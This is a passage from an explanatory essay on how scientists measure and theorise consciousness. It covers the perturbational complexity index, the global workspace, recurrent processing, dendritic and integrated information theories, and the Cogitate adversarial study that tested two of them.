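The third step uses a method by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. We read the table as one long list and start a new phrase whenever the list does something that we could not have copied from earlier in it. An alternating list of 16 digits needs only three phrases, because the third repeats what came before:

0 | 1 | 01010101010101

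A less regular list of the same length needs six:

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

We then divide by the number of phrases we would expect in a random list. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula

index = number of phrases ÷ (L × H / log₂ L),

where L is the length of the list and H is the entropy per digit, which is 1 bit if half of the digits are 1s. For a list of 65,536 digits, half of them 1s, the expected number is 65,536/16 = 4,096. A response that needed 2,048 phrases would score 0.5, and an alternating one would score almost zero.

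A response is easy to compress if it stays in one place, because most patches do nothing, or if activity rises and falls together across the whole cortex, because all the patches do the same thing. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and differs from place to place.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) reports results from 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon gave values below the cutoff, while wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia gave values above it. People under ketamine do not respond but often describe vivid dreams afterwards, so the index seems to track experience and not just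 the ability to react.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the cutoff to separate these same 150 people. They then applied it to patients they had not used to set it, and Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow:

| Patients above the cutoff | First study | Moscow study |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious (some purposeful behaviour) | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
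| Unresponsive (awake, but only reflexes) | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |

Together, the studies missed 3 of 50 minimally conscious patients, or 6 per cent. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate for the unresponsive patients, because some of them are probably conscious and nobody knows which. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a seemingly unaware woman whom Adrian Owen and his team scanned about twenty years ago. When they told her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, her brain activity looked like that of healthy people imagining the same things. In Moscow, doctors had six-month outcomes for three of the four unresponsive patients with high scores. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved.

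The equipment is demanding, but *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a faster version of the test that needs fewer electrodes and still detected 91.9 per cent of minimally conscious patients. Neither version shows what a patient is experiencing or why a complex response should go with any experience. Answering those questions requires a theory of what the neural interactions do.

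### Ignition and broadcast

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised systems process information at the same time without any experience. They compete for access to a network of neurons with long axons that links the sensory areas to the parietal and prefrontal cortex. On this account, the winning system's information becomes conscious because the network broadcasts it to memory, speech and planning all at once.

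The broadcast begins with "ignition", a sudden jump in activity. A very simple model can produce one. Suppose a group of neurons adds its input from the senses to feedback from distant regions, which send back 2 units whenever the group's activity reaches 3. An input of 2.9 produces activity of 2.9 and no feedback. An input of 3 triggers the feedback, so activity jumps to 5. If the input then falls to 1, activity is still 3, which is just enough to keep the feedback going. A tiny difference in the stimulus can therefore determine whether the response is weak or strong and self-sustaining.

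Some experiments show this kind of jump. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images, they often miss the second if it comes too soon after the first. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) that people tend either to see the second target or to miss it, with few cases in between.

Other experiments suggest that some of the frontal activity comes from reporting an experience rather than having it. When each eye sees a different picture, people's experience switches back and forth between the two. Researchers can track these switches without asking people to report them, for example from eye movements. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige report that frontal activity in such studies follows introspection and reporting more than the picture people see. They add that this does not refute the workspace theory, because without a report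 we are less sure what people experienced.

### Feedback within the senses

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks experience begins before information is broadcast across the brain. When we see something, signals first sweep forward from V1 through the visual areas, and then higher areas send signals back to lower ones. In his recurrent processing theory, the forward sweep is unconscious and the feedback within sensory cortex is enough for experience, even if the information never reaches the systems that would let us report it.

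In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested whether feedback matters. A magnetic pulse over V5, an area that processes movement, made people see moving flashes of light. When a second pulse disrupted V1 about 5 to 45 milliseconds later, they often did not see the movement. V5 had already responded by then, so seeing the movement seems to have depended on feedback from V5 to V1. But the volunteers had to report what they saw, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback is enough without a broadcast.

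In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could name only four or five letters, although many said they had seen them all. But when a tone just after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in any row. So about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. Supporters of Lamme's theory say that people experienced all nine and could broadcast only a few. Workspace theorists can say that the brain held the other letters unconsciously until the tone selected them. Both sides expect the same answers from the volunteers, so the experiment cannot decide between them.

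### Two kinds of input to one cell

In 2020 Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed that experience depends on what happens inside pyramidal neurons, which are large cells in the cortex. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Tracing consciousness down to the cell* explains the idea for general readers. Signals from the senses reach these cells near the cell body, while signals about context arrive at the far end of the dendrites. When a phone rings, for example, the context includes whether the ringtone is ours or a neighbour's.

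Experiments on slices of rat brain have shown how a cell can combine sensory and contextual signals. A sensory signal alone may produce one spike, and a weak contextual signal alone may produce none. If the two arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, they trigger a long electrical event in the upper dendrite and the cell fires a burst of spikes. The burst signals to other cells that the sensory input fits its context.

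On this theory, anaesthetics remove consciousness by disconnecting the upper dendrites from the cell body. Suzuki and Larkum used light to activate the upper dendrites in mice. This strongly affected the cell bodies' firing in awake mice, but had little effect under several anaesthetics. The result is a promising link between single cells and whole-brain states. It doesn't establish that this disconnection removes experience, since anaesthetics change much else in the brain.

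Leiden Psychology Blog says that one neuron may "condense the main features of conscious perception". This means that a single cell can combine a stimulus with its context, not that it has experiences. Aru and his colleagues also think that consciousness requires the cells to take part in larger loops through the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. The theory may be compatible with the previous two, since bursts could help start the feedback or the ignition. *Consciousness in the Brain* also suggests that current theories may describe parts of one larger system.

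### From experience to causal structure

Tononi's integrated information theory starts from experience and asks what could be its physical basis. It begins with claims that are supposed to be true of every possible experience, called axioms, and turns each into a requirement on physical systems:

| Every experience... | So its physical basis must... |
|---|---|
| exists | be able to make and undergo changes |
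| exists for its subject | have effects on itself |
| is specific | be in a state with a specific cause and effect |
| is unified | not divide into causally independent parts |
| has definite limits | include some units and exclude all others |
| has structure | contain parts with causes and effects of their own, which relate to one another |

The theory measures unity with a quantity called integrated information, or Φ (phi). In a simplified version, two units, A and B, can form a loop, where each copies the other's last state, or a chain, where B copies A but A gets its state from outside. To measure how much a connection matters, we replace its signal with a coin toss and calculate how much less information the present state gives about the next one. If the connection fully determines the receiving unit's next state, the loss is 1 bit.

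| | Loss if we cut A's effect on B | Loss if we cut B's effect on A | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chain | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

We use the smaller loss because a system is only as unified as its weakest division. In the chain, B has no effect on A, so cutting from B to A loses nothing, and the chain as a whole has no experience. The loop has a tiny amount. To calculate the full measure, we also include the causes of the present state and compare every way of dividing the system.

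Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because even 100 units can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. But the theory gives a plausible account of the cerebellum, which should have a low Φ because its circuits are nearly independent, and of dreamless sleep, when regions of cortex affect one another less. The complexity index grew out of these ideas but does not measure Φ, and workspace theorists also expect activity to spread less in an unconscious brain.

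### Grids

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that very simple systems can have as much integrated information (Φ) as we like. One example is a square grid of exclusive-or gates, each connected to its neighbours in both directions. Cutting the grid in half breaks about 100 links if it has 10,000 gates, and about 1,000 if it has a million. The theory adjusts for the size of the pieces, so we can't get a low value by cutting off a corner. Φ therefore grows with the side of the grid, and a large enough grid would have more of it than a human brain, although it does nothing intelligent. Aaronson thought a theory with this result must be wrong, because it fails in one of the few cases where we are sure of the answer.

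Tononi accepted the result and denied that it was absurd. He pointed out that parts of our visual cortex are arranged like a grid, and that we experience an extended space when we stare at a blank wall, which takes no intelligence. He thought that once the theory has succeeded with human brains, we should trust what it implies about grids.

This is consistent, but a theory's success with brains supports what it implies about grids only if it has identified which feature of brains matters for experience. Brains also have neurons, metabolism, broadcasts and bodies, which grids lack. Our intuition that a grid feels nothing is weak evidence, but the theory's evidence that a grid feels something is so far not much stronger.

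### Unfolding a loop

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige call "logical rather than empirical". Any network with loops that runs for a limited time can be replaced by one without loops. To unfold the two-unit loop for three steps, we build four pairs of units, and each later pair copies the one before it with the places swapped. Each pair reaches the state the loop would have had at that step, but no signal returns to an earlier unit, so integration is zero.

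In principle, we could unfold a brain this way. With one copy of its 86 billion neurons for each millisecond, a one-minute conversation would take 60,000 copies, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ units. The unfolded brain would give the same answers as the original, including answers about what it was experiencing. If we trust those answers, integrated information theory is false, and if we don't, it is hard to see how anyone's answers could support the theory.

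Some defenders think the argument has a hidden premise about brain states. Others reply that it relies on behaviourism, because it counts only a system's behaviour as evidence. They say we can compare people's reports with their brain activity, then apply what we learn to systems whose reports mislead us. This reply is reasonable, since biologists often extend a theory beyond the cases where they can check it. But everyone we can study has a brain full of loops. Their reports can show that experience goes with certain kinds of activity, but not whether it depends on the loops themselves or on what the brain computes with them.

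Other theories have the same problem. Recurrent processing theory also requires loops. Chalmers's principle doesn't guarantee that an unfolded brain has experiences either, because an unfolded brain is organised differently from ours. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on more than inputs and outputs has to allow that a system could behave just like us and feel nothing.

### A test that rivals agreed on

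In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. By then the Cogitate Consortium was already testing the theory against workspace theory. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 were scanned with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which follows activity from moment to moment. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown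 for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, so most of the pictures required no response even though they were clearly visible.

| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone sees | The back of the cortex carries the most information | Prefrontal cortex carries it too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
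| While the picture is visible | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and when it vanishes | Some sites at the back stayed active, and prefrontal cortex responded only when the picture appeared |
| Links between regions | Visual areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Visual areas synchronise briefly with prefrontal cortex | Synchrony at the back was brief, and the planned measure gave no clear support for the prefrontal link |

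Workspace theory predicts a response in prefrontal cortex when a picture disappears, because people see it disappear and their conscious contents change. The main problem for the theory is that none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the planned analysis, although the same method found it at ten sites in visual cortex. Prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which individual face or object people were looking at.

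Integrated information theory did better on duration, since 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture was shown. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although people could still see the face. The lack of lasting synchrony was a more serious problem, because the theory holds that the connections between neurons partly determine an experience. That result is limited by having only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

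*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* defends workspace theory by arguing that the response to each picture's appearance came when predicted, even for pictures that did not matter to the task. It also points out that everyone could see every picture, so the experiment could not test the theory's central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. This is a fair limit on what the study can show, but it doesn't explain why there was no such response when the pictures vanished. A workspace theorist might say that people hardly noticed the blank screen.

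### After Cogitate

Highfield reports that Owen and Melvyn Goodale argued in 2026 that both theories had survived the study largely intact because such theories are "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". Ferrante and colleagues had noted that, because they tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, a supporter could change the location and keep the central idea. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think the bigger problem is that theories share predictions. Recurrent processing theory and one of the tested theories both predict that the back of the cortex carries what we see, so confirming this does not favour either of those two over the other.

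The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts both worked on Cogitate. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), they question the research's assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. If they are right, someone who looks at a face for a second and a half may not experience it the whole time, and we would no longer know how long the matching brain activity should last.

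*Methodological issues in consciousness research* noted in 2025 that Cogitate was the only project in its funding programme to have published results so far. Since then, other groups have published detailed plans:

- Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies could supply recordings from single neurons, which Cogitate lacked.
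- *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* tests a prediction that few other theories would make. If integrated information theory is correct, differences in the connections between neurons should distort how we experience space, even where the neurons are silent.
- Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, test the idea that what we experience changes only when we actively sample the world, by moving our eyes or shifting attention. They use a display in which a still dot seems to vanish behind a moving pattern. Either people look towards the place where the dot was, or they keep their eyes still and the display moves to give the same image. The dot should reappear sooner when they look.

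Some neuroscientists think that all these theories are about the wrong part of the brain. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports an argument that basic experience depends on the brainstem. Stimulating the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds, but it almost never causes pain. This isn't decisive, because pain may need a pattern of cortical activity too complicated for an electrode to produce. Low complexity scores don't refute the idea either, because if a patient's brainstem produced a simple feeling that never reached the cortex, she couldn't tell anyone about it later.

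### Correlating, predicting and deriving

A theory correlates neural activity with experience if it identifies neural activity that differs when people report different experiences. It predicts experience if we can use it to tell in advance what will happen in new cases. It derives experience if it lets us deduce from the neural facts that there must be an experience, as we can deduce from facts about H₂O molecules that water must boil.

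| | Correlates | Predicts | Derives experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes, though partly with reporting | Sudden ignition, with some success, but not what happens when a picture vanishes | No, it derives availability for report |
| Recurrent processing | Yes, with seeing | That blocking feedback removes an experience, with some support | No |
| Dendritic integration | Yes, with wakefulness and anaesthesia | That cutting off the upper dendrites removes consciousness, so far tested mainly in animals | No |
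| Integrated information | Yes, but only through substitutes for Φ | Lasting activity, with partial success, and lasting synchrony, without success | No, it derives causal requirements from experience |

Workspace theory comes closest to the kind of explanation found in molecular biology. In the model of ignition, feedback turns a small difference into a large one, and if we know where the signals go, we can work out which systems will receive the information. This explains how the information becomes available for speech and planning, but not why experience goes with it. *Illuminating consciousness* describes workspace theory as mainly a theory of access, and says that recurrent processing theory is likewise meant to explain the mechanisms of perception, not why perception feels like anything. If neither theory was meant to solve the hard problem, leaving it unsolved doesn't count against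 them. Dendritic integration theory also leaves it unsolved. We can follow the electrical events from the two inputs to the burst, but they give us no reason to expect the burst to go with an experience.

Integrated information theory is meant to address the hard problem, but it starts with experience and works out what the physical basis must be like. Someone could dispute the steps, for example by accepting that experience is unified but denying that this unity has to consist in causes and effects. Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that anything with experience must have an integrated structure. It doesn't follow that anything with an integrated structure has experience, just as fish needing water doesn't mean that every pond has fish.

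Tononi gets from structure to experience by adding that an experience is identical to a certain causal structure. Papineau defends this kind of identity, and a dualist could instead treat the link as a psychophysical law. If the claim is correct, someone with enough computing power could calculate which systems have experiences and how those experiences are structured, even for the grid, but we could not learn from the grid whether the calculation was right.
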